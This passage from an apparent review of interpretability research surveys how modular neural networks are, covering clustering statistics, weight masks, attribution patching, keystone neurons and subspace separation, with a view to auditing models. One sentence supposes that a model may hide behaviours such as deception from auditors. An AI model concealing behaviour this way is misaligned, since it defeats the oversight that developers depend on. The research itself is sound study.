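If clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. A top-ranked cluster contributes 3.69 to the average and a bottom-ranked one only 0.03, so a few top-ranked clusters can raise it a lot. Suppose 30% of clusters rank above all their random groups and the other 70% rank below all of theirs. The statistic is then 1.12, above the baseline, although most clusters matter less than random neurons do.

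The effect measure instead describes the typical cluster. It averages 2x/(x + μ) across clusters, where x is a cluster's result and μ is the mean for its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means a typical cluster's result is about 10% above μ.

| Network | Basis of the clusters | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
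|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | weights, whole network | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | weights, by layer | 2.15 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 | activations, whole network | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | activations, by layer | 1.66 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | weights, whole network | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | weights, by layer | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
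| ResNet-18 | activations, whole network | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 | activations, by layer | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In VGG-16, an unusual number of clusters were important, and the typical cluster was important too. An effect of 1.21 corresponds to roughly 50% more damage than a random group causes. In ResNet-18, which is closer to the general pattern, some clusters were unusually important but the typical one was not. Across 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the Fisher statistic was significantly above its baseline in 19, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five, four of which were VGG-16.

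The clusters did not correspond to classes. In VGG-16, removing a cluster damaged classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The only significant class ranges came from weight-based clusters in a smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Clustering that whole network gave a Fisher statistic of 2.12 and an effect of 0.41, so a few clusters were closely tied to particular classes, while most were tied to them far less than random groups were.

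The clusters were coherent in the input features they responded to. Visualisation scores were significantly high in 15 of 20 combinations, though in none of the four for small convolutional networks. In a network that added two digits shown side by side, almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image. A person can describe that role, but Hod and colleagues note that the method itself identifies neither a cluster's subtask nor its relations with other clusters. They offer it as a way to screen for clusters worth studying.

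Duplicate neurons could produce the same results, because near-copies would fall into one cluster, respond to the same image, and do more damage when removed together than random neurons would. To test this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or a weight penalty, both of which encourage redundancy. Three of the four clustering methods still gave Fisher statistics for importance above the baseline, and the effect measures rose from 0.68–0.96 to 0.99–1.05. Duplication is therefore unlikely to explain the importance results. It could still explain the coherence results, because the paper's corresponding figures for visualisation scores repeat the importance figures almost digit for digit, apparently by mistake, and so can't be used to test this.

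A part that matters more than random parts may still not be specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied the same kind of control to five language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For most of six tasks, switching off the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that a task relied on did more damage than switching off a random set of the same size and mix. But switching off another task's set did almost as much damage. A task lost only 0.7 percentage points more when its own set was removed than when another task's was, using one method of choosing the components, and 5.4 points more using a second method. For sets of individual neurons, the differences were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

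### Searching for the weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a task first and then searched for the part of the network that performs it:

1. Train the network on all its tasks, then freeze the weights.
2. Give every weight an on-off switch with an adjustable probability of being on, initially 0.9.
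3. Train only the switches, on one task, with a penalty for leaving weights on. A switch then tends to stay on only if the task needs that weight.
4. Fix each switch at its more probable setting. The weights still on are the module for that task.

Csordás and colleagues used a binary mask that either keeps or removes each weight. If the mask allowed intermediate values, training it could rescale the weights and so build a new function. They masked weights instead of neurons because several computations can share a neuron while relying on different weights.

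A mask that keeps only the module tests sufficiency strictly, because it removes everything else in the network. Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps the rest, which tests exclusivity and shows whether other tasks need the module's weights.

Training the switches could create an ability the network didn't have, since other researchers had found useful masks even in networks with random weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If the masked layers computed something new, they should no longer work with the untouched ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on one of the arithmetic tasks below, and a smaller version of that network behaved normally.

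### Specialisation without reuse

Programmers who write modular software usually want to keep different functions in different places and to call the same routine each time the program needs a given function. Csordás and colleagues tested trained networks for both properties. A network shows specialisation if it uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

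The test of specialisation gave a network two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and the network had to output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which favours sharing. The test of reuse, called double addition, required the network to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The most efficient solution would be to learn one adder and use it twice.

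Every mask was sufficient, reaching 100% accuracy on its own task and 3% or less on the other, where guessing gives about 1%. The inverted masks separated the two tests:

| Test | Network | Module removed | Accuracy on that module's task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
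| Add or multiply | LSTM (recurrent) | addition | 2% | 6% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM (recurrent) | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Double addition | feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Double addition | feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% |
| Double addition | LSTM (recurrent) | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Double addition | LSTM (recurrent) | c + d | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication were partly specialised. They shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. But in both networks, removing the multiplication module ruined addition too. A developer who tested only whether each module could do its task alone would have missed this dependence. Removing fewer weights might have disabled multiplication with less damage to addition, since an inverted mask removes the weights the two tasks share as well as those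 only multiplication uses.

In the double-addition task, the network learned addition twice, in two nearly independent modules. Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether two computations share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on whether they are the same function.

To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers edited a trained network to give both sums identical input and output weights. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. This shows that the method can detect reuse and that a single adder can serve both sums in such a network, although ordinary training didn't produce one. They suggest this is because reuse requires the network to route different data to the same place in the same format, which is hard to learn when the same weights have to do both the routing and the computing.

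A further experiment trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. Each task had a new first layer to undo the scrambling, so the tasks could have shared all the later layers. But they shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of unused ones.

### Checking one copy of a function

If a network holds two copies of a function, an audit of one leaves the other unchecked. Suppose an auditor finds the adder for a + b and verifies it on every pair of numbers. The adder for c + d has different weights and could still fail on some pair. Likewise, repairing one adder doesn't repair the other. Parnas's line-storage module, by contrast, needed checking or repairing only once.

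In one variant, Csordás and colleagues removed the a + b module from the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers intact. The network still got both sums right about 90% of the time. They suggest that it contained several subnetworks that could each solve the problem, though they could not explain why this appeared only when the outer layers were intact. When they also trimmed the outer layers to the weights the full task needs, accuracy on a + b fell to 7% in the feedforward network. Whether the module looked like the only part able to compute a + b therefore depended on what else the researchers removed.

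An auditor can also miss weights by searching with examples that are too simple. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on school mathematics, such as sorting numbers and differentiating polynomials, then trained masks on only the easy problems. The resulting modules did worse than the full network on hard problems, even though the same rules govern both. The networks evidently used extra weights for the harder cases.

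Evidence from language models is mixed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained similar masks over the connections between components in GPT-2, penalising each new mask for overlapping with earlier ones. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found two sets of connections that each chose the right name every time. Each set contained less than 4% of all the connections, and the two shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. An auditor who studied one set would have a working explanation of the behaviour but would miss nearly all of the other set.

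These sets are less independent than the two adders, however. When the first set was removed, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second set's connections were still in place. The second set therefore could not take over. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that a search can return structurally different circuits that are interchangeable versions of one function, so the number of circuits found is not the number of copies. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a second search, run after the circuit for a concept was removed, found no strong compact backup, though it could have missed a more spread-out one.

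Language models also reuse parts more than the small arithmetic networks did. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found one circuit handling both digits and Spanish number words. Double addition therefore doesn't show that large models duplicate most of what they do, but it does mean that an auditor needs evidence that only one module performs a function before relying on a check of that module.

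### Parts found by task and parts found by clustering

Csordás and colleagues also found weights that served single image classes, which seems to conflict with the finding that clusters did not. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, so that the masks would drop any weights only that class needed. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in a much deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes changed little.

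Both results can be right, because mask training finds the individual weights that matter to a chosen class, while clustering groups whole neurons without using any information about classes. A network can contain weights used only to recognise trucks without having a cluster of truck neurons. The mask result may also overstate the separation. When the training images include no trucks, mask training favours turning off any weights that push the network towards answering "truck", so some of the lost accuracy could come from suppressing that answer rather than losing the ability to detect trucks.

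How cleanly such parts separate also depends on training. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, measured how much each weight mattered to each rule, and kept only the weights that scored highest for one rule. When training included no penalty on the size of the weights, these parts were large and performed their rule only incompletely. With a strong enough penalty, much smaller parts performed it almost as well as the full network. A score for how specialized the important weights were to single rules rose from 0.28 to 0.88 in the deepest hidden layer, while the first layer stayed largely shared. Developers may therefore be able to train for separable parts, though nobody has shown that this penalty has the same effect in a large language model.

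### When clustering methods disagree

All these tests depend on how the researcher groups neurons or weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much the results change with the definition of similar neurons. They used 249 small digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and clustered the neurons in each layer using each of eight similarity measures.

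Four of the eight measures are "upstream", meaning that they compare how neurons respond to inputs. Two neurons count as similar if their activity varies together across images, or if the same small changes to an image affect both. The other measures are "downstream" and compare neurons' effects on outputs. Here, two neurons count as similar if small changes in their activity move the network's outputs in the same direction, or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other. Each of these four criteria has a raw and a normalised version.

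For each measure, an algorithm looked for the clusters with the highest modularity score Q, computed here from similarity instead of connection weights:

Q = sum over clusters of [share of all similarity that lies inside the cluster − (share of all similarity that involves the cluster's neurons)²]

The squared term is the share of similarity that would fall inside the cluster if similarity did not depend on cluster membership. Q is 0 when every neuron is in one cluster, and 0.5 when there are two equal clusters with no similarity between them.

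Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other, although Lange and colleagues had expected broad agreement. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, so clusters on which those measures agree need not reflect anything the network has learned.

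A high Q can also be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than any other regularisation method in the study but barely changed the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of each other, and suggested that this may explain why Filan and colleagues found clearer clusters in the weights of networks trained with dropout. Clusters of near-copies need not correspond to separate steps of a computation.

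Hod and colleagues, on the other hand, reported that their four ways of clustering gave similar results. They were comparing scores for importance and coherence, whereas Lange and colleagues compared which neurons each cluster contained. Two divisions can score equally well and still disagree about membership, as four imaginary neurons show:

| Neuron | Responds to | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left half of the image | first output |
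| 2 | left half of the image | second output |
| 3 | right half of the image | first output |
| 4 | right half of the image | second output |

An upstream measure groups neuron 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while a downstream measure groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. If neurons that share the relevant property have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, both divisions have a modularity (Q) of 0.5. Both are also useful, since removing a cluster in the first division stops the network from using half of the image, and removing one in the second disables an output.

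The four methods that Hod and colleagues used also don't cover the contrast that Lange and colleagues found between upstream and downstream methods, because none of the four was purely downstream. Clustering by activations is an upstream method, and clustering by weights mixes upstream and downstream by counting both incoming and outgoing connections. The four methods' scores weren't always close, either. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Fisher statistics for visualisation scores were 2.34 and 2.67 with activation-based clusters, but 1.46 and 1.00 with weight-based ones.

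An auditor therefore has to choose a definition of a module that suits the danger being investigated. Upstream modules are suited to finding neurons that react to a suspicious phrase, and downstream modules are suited to finding neurons that produce a harmful kind of answer. Conclusions about one set of modules don't transfer to the other.

Methods from the same family can also disagree. Li and Subramani's two methods both estimate how much each component affects the model's answer, yet the sets of attention heads and perceptrons they picked for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The sets that one of the methods picked for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

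## Specialised neurons in large language models

Li and Subramani found tasks easier to separate by individual neurons than by whole components. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) have since found sharp separation in far larger models in a broader study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They ranked the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, by importance to each of 46 tasks. A module here is the small set of neurons that matter most to one task or one kind of task.

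### Two forerunners

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) divided the neurons in each layer of T5, an older Google language model, into groups. Neurons that were good at predicting the same kind of thing, such as word meanings or facts, tended to fall into the same groups. Adding noise to about 3% of the groups cut average accuracy on a set of classification tasks by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. But the researchers had chosen those groups for their combined importance to four tasks, and the noise also hurt performance on five tasks they hadn't used to make the choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that each group did a separate job.

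Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, took the language model Mistral 7B and removed neurons that were unusually active on one kind of text until its accuracy at predicting that text fell by 20%. Accuracy on related subjects mostly fell together. Removing the neurons for medical papers cut accuracy on exam questions in professional medicine to 65% of its normal level, while accuracy on astronomy stayed at 97%. Oddly, removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons for the proceedings themselves. The pattern of shared neurons between subjects also partly appeared in a model with random weights, so shared neurons alone don't show that training has produced specialisation.

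### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues' tasks fall into four domains: language (8 tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9 tasks, such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (9 tasks, such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network of regions in the human brain. Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers.

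To find the neurons that matter to a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if they replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other:

1. Run the model on an original prompt, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and on the alternative, "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Record every neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
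2. Subtract each neuron's activation on the alternative from its activation on the original. A large difference means that the neuron responds to the change from several keys to one.
3. Compute the gradient for each neuron, which is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change per unit of activation, judging from a very small change.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task. This total is the neuron's score.
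5. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores. Depending on the model, this is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and a gradient of 0.4. Its score for this pair is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might have the same difference in activation but a gradient of zero, and therefore a score of zero, because nothing later in the network uses its signal to choose the verb.

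The method is fast because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons. Replacing neurons one at a time would take more than a million runs for each pair of prompts. The estimate assumes that the answer changes in proportion to the activation, which is only roughly true, so the researchers checked their results by actually replacing activations.

### Overlap and damage

For each pair of tasks, the researchers divided the number of top neurons the tasks shared by the number that appeared in either task's set. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks typically share about 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6% if they are not.

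They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model performed a different task. The replacement values came from the second task's alternative prompt, so they pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
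|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons were the most selective, affecting other language tasks about 44 times as much as non-language tasks. Together with the formal reasoning results, this amounts to a double dissociation. Social reasoning was the weakest case, with no statistically significant difference in damage (p = 0.074). The overall pattern appeared in all six models, which come from four families.

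The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Switching off language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while switching off physical-reasoning neurons led the model to wrong conclusions in grammatical prose. This was a single example, and the researchers had to switch off 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

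Han and colleagues suggest that training produces this division because it reduces interference. If the same neurons handled social and physical reasoning, their signals would mix when a prompt needed both, and learning about one could overwrite what the network had learned about the other. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

### GPT-2 and the controls for shared vocabulary

The four domains could also have come from the test materials. To check, the researchers ran the same procedure on the small version of GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but no more than 9% of the time in any reasoning domain. Independent guesses would give 25%, but in the reasoning domains the model usually gave the same answer to both prompts.

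Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high excluding the language tasks. The materials therefore don't produce separate reasoning domains in every model. It is less clear that the ability to reason explains the difference, because GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Attribution scores also mean little when a model barely distinguishes between two prompts.

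Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. The researchers therefore grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, and grouping by shared words scored 0.12. The best of four measures of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39.

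Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, whichever measure of similarity the researchers used. The extra overlap was smallest when they controlled for sentence meaning, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.38 for shared words, so similar subject matter probably explains part of the result. These controls don't account for similarity between the answers. Many of the formal tasks call for a number, so some of the neurons they share may help to write numbers rather than calculate them.

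### What the averages leave out

The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

The choice of tasks also raises the average overlap within domains, because close variants of a task naturally share neurons. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic problems that differ mainly in their format, operations and number of terms, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with words like "this" and "those". Even so, more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are typically missing from the top set of another task in its domain. Each domain therefore looks more like a group of partly overlapping sets than a single module. An analyst who understood the neurons for one social task would still need to study most of the neurons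 for another.

The type of ablation matters a great deal to a developer who wants to remove a capability, because feeding neurons misleading values does more harm than removing their contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, feeding misleading values to formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when the same neurons were set to their average values and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For social reasoning, the losses were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points. The model evidently did not need most of what these neurons contributed, which is poor evidence of exclusivity. The experiment does not show how much a task suffers from losing its own neurons, because the researchers tested each set only on other tasks.

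The domains also don't correspond to kinds of dangerous behaviour. Han and colleagues chose them in advance from neuroscience, and none of the 46 tasks tests deception or knowledge of weapons. A lie may draw on several domains. Knowledge of weapons consists largely of facts, and the study has no domain for recalling facts. Researchers could apply attribution patching to such behaviours, but they would need many matched prompts on which the model reliably shows the behaviour, and these are difficult to get when a model may be hiding it.

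### Is there a single language module?

Han and colleagues drew six of their eight language tasks from one collection of grammar tests. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used more varied tasks and found less unity. They compared five formal tasks, which involve getting the form of language right, with five functional tasks, which use language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation, in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

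For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and perceptrons that could do the task nearly alone. They ranked the connections by a refined version of attribution patching, then added them in order until the circuit preserved at least 85% of the model's performance while all the other connections carried activations from an altered prompt. The circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections on average.

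Circuits for two formal tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for circuits for a formal and a functional task. This small difference gives little support to the idea that language has a single region in the model. Only closely related tasks had much higher overlap, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, at 0.43.

The researchers also tested each circuit on the other tasks, and here the formal and functional tasks did separate. They scored the circuits on a scale where 0 is the performance of a model working entirely from the altered prompt and 1 is that of the intact model. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit from one formal task was tested on another formal task, and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The separation was even clearer when the researchers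 built circuits from individual neurons.

Circuits can therefore share few connections and still be partly interchangeable, so an auditor who measured only overlap would underestimate how related two tasks are. But at a score of 0.11, a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, which is far from sufficient for language as a whole. Han and colleagues raise a different objection, that the functional category combines kinds of reasoning that the brain handles separately.

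### Keystone neurons

Some neurons seem to matter to every task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. They selected the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four prompts, then switched off progressively more of them to see when the model failed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off just 90 of these neurons, or 0.007% of the model's total, reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero. Switching off 90 random neurons lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Ji and colleagues call the critical neurons keystone neurons. They also count channels in the attention layers as neurons, whereas Han and colleagues count only neurons in the perceptrons.

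Five separate groups of prompts identified nearly the same keystone neurons in most models. Holding these neurons at their average activation was as harmful as switching them off, so the network depends on their changing values and not just on a constant signal.

The zero scores probably overstate what the models lost. MMLU questions have four options, so a model with no knowledge that still picked an answer would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Llama's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522, so it had lost even its basic ability to predict text.

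Attribution patching would tend to miss keystone neurons. Their activity is high but relatively steady, so it may differ little between an original prompt and its alternative, which would give them a low score. A list of the neurons that distinguish one answer from another can therefore leave out neurons the model needs to answer at all. A complete account of a task would have to include both kinds. A developer trying to remove one capability would have to leave the keystone neurons alone, even if the capability depended on them.

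### Why weight clustering finds so much less

Clustering by connection weights found groups that were usually only slightly more separate than those in shuffled networks. Much of the contrast with Han and colleagues' results comes from which neurons each method counts. Their 46 sets of top neurons would cover only 4.6% of the neurons in a model's perceptrons even if the sets did not overlap, whereas a clustering algorithm has to assign every neuron to a group.

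In Han and colleagues' figures, the separation weakens as they include more neurons. The overlaps here are averages over the six models. The losses from misleading values are for Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain counted equally.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Points lost within a domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
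| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap is more than five times as high within domains as across them when each set contains 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high when each contains 5%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% reflects neurons that matter in several domains. Damaging one domain more thoroughly also damages the others more. A network with small specialised groups among a much larger number of general-purpose neurons would appear modular under attribution patching and nearly monolithic under a clustering algorithm.

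Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons by their activity instead of their weights, but still assigned every neuron to a group. They sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and a collection of prompts into matching groups. Their algorithm favoured groups whose neurons were especially active on that group's prompts, and penalised very small groups. The resulting modules had recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When they asked for 20 modules instead of 10, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing.

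In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, neurons were on average about 0.7 standard deviations more active on their own module's prompts than on prompts in general, a real but modest difference. A simple classifier using the average activity of 15 modules correctly identified the category of a new prompt 82% of the time, compared with 79% for modules from k-means. The modules can't overlap because Yu and colleagues required each neuron to belong to exactly one, so their separateness is an assumption of the method, not a finding. High activity during a task also doesn't show that the model needs those neurons to perform it.

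A neuron's weights carry some information about its function. Pochinkov and colleagues compared the neurons they selected by subject with clusters based on each neuron's incoming weights. In Mistral, the two groupings matched better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where Han and colleagues found many of their reasoning neurons.

The two approaches also differ in what they measure. An n-cut measures how much connection weight runs between groups of neurons, while overlap measures how far tasks use the same neurons. Two groups with no neurons in common can still exchange a lot of information. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for all four domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers and write to the same residual stream. Ablating a task's top neurons caused only small losses in other domains, which suggests that those neurons have little influence on unrelated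 answers, but most of the tasks were designed to exercise one domain at a time. Han and colleagues point out that predicting a word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and knowledge of physics together. The ablations don't measure how strongly the domains interact on prompts like that, which an auditor would need to know.

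## Parts that do not line up with neurons

Some neurons in Han and colleagues' models mattered for several kinds of task. The models could still be modular, because separate computations can use different subspaces of the same neurons' activations.

### How two functions can share every neuron

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to a combination of unrelated things. A simple rotation can produce it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry two unrelated numbers, a and b, which two different functions need. It could give each number its own neuron, or it could rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

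neuron 1 = (a − b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a + b)/√2

Later layers can still recover both numbers exactly, because a = (neuron 2 + neuron 1)/√2 and b = (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2. The table shows how removing either a neuron or a direction affects a = 3 and b = 1.

| Removed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3 | 1 |
| neuron 1 | 0 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
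| neuron 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| the direction that carries a | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| the direction that carries b | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Switching off either neuron corrupts both numbers, so an experimenter who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the two functions are inseparable. Testing directions that combine the neurons reveals a double dissociation. Removing the direction in which both neurons rise together erases a and leaves b unchanged, while removing the direction in which one rises as the other falls erases b and leaves a unchanged.

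A further complication is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Three features in a plane can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart, and at that spacing a reading along one picks up minus half of each of the others. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so any two interfere only slightly, and the network can tolerate this as long as few features are active at once.

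Saha and colleagues point out that neither idea settles whether a network is modular. A network with mixed neurons may still have separate subspaces, or it may have none.

### Searching for separate subspaces

To find out, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activity by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. They allow the matrix progressively more freedom:

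- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it works only if each function has neurons of its own.
- An orthogonal map rotates the activity and preserves all lengths and angles. It would work in the two-neuron example.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear, so it can work when the directions for A and B are not at right angles. The researchers limit how unequally it may stretch different directions.

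Each family includes the one before it, so the most restricted family that works shows how the network has laid out the two functions.

The clearest tests used recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 neuroscience tasks. Two of the tasks have nothing in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers trained the matrix so that each block held enough information for its own task. They then set one block to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on new trials.

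The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to zero. In another set of networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a display, removing the motion subspace cut average accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8% and on colour from 87.2% to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended one is 3.6, so these averages give a score of 0.28.

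For the two unrelated tasks, the result depended on the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. With softplus, dividing up whole neurons gave 0.59, and rotation raised this to 0.73. With tanh, which levels off at both ends, dividing up whole neurons gave 0.00, the best permutation only 0.08, an orthogonal map 0.37, and an invertible map 0.47. Earlier researchers had examined tanh networks neuron by neuron and concluded that they had no modular structure.

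The motion and colour networks also show why damaging part of a network is a better test of whether the network depends on it than reading information from it. A single direction in their activity predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, and another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks carried the information there without depending on it.

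### Subspaces in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues tested larger pretrained models with retrieval instead of damage. They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and trained the matrix to group versions of the same photograph in a content block and different photographs in the same style in a style block. For each of 10,000 new images, they then looked up the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the share of style-block neighbours that match the image's style, divided by the share of content-block neighbours that do. The content ratio is the share of content-block neighbours that match the image's content, divided by the share of style-block neighbours that do, and a value of 1 for either ratio means no separation.

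For language models, the researchers paired sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Here a score of 0 means both blocks find the right match equally often, and a score of 1 means only the intended block finds it. The table shows results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Map | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Grammar score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
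|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

No division of whole neurons separated the functions in either model, but more flexible maps did. The other vision models gave similar results, except for the ResNet family, where even invertible maps produced ratios of at most about 1.25. The meaning scores call for some caution because paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match.

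Retrieval shows what information a subspace holds, but not whether the network uses it. The motion and colour networks held information in directions they did not depend on, so the retrieval results don't show that Swin-Base recognises objects through one subspace and textures through another. Saha and colleagues propose testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition fails while texture judgments survive.

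### Could the search have created the modules?

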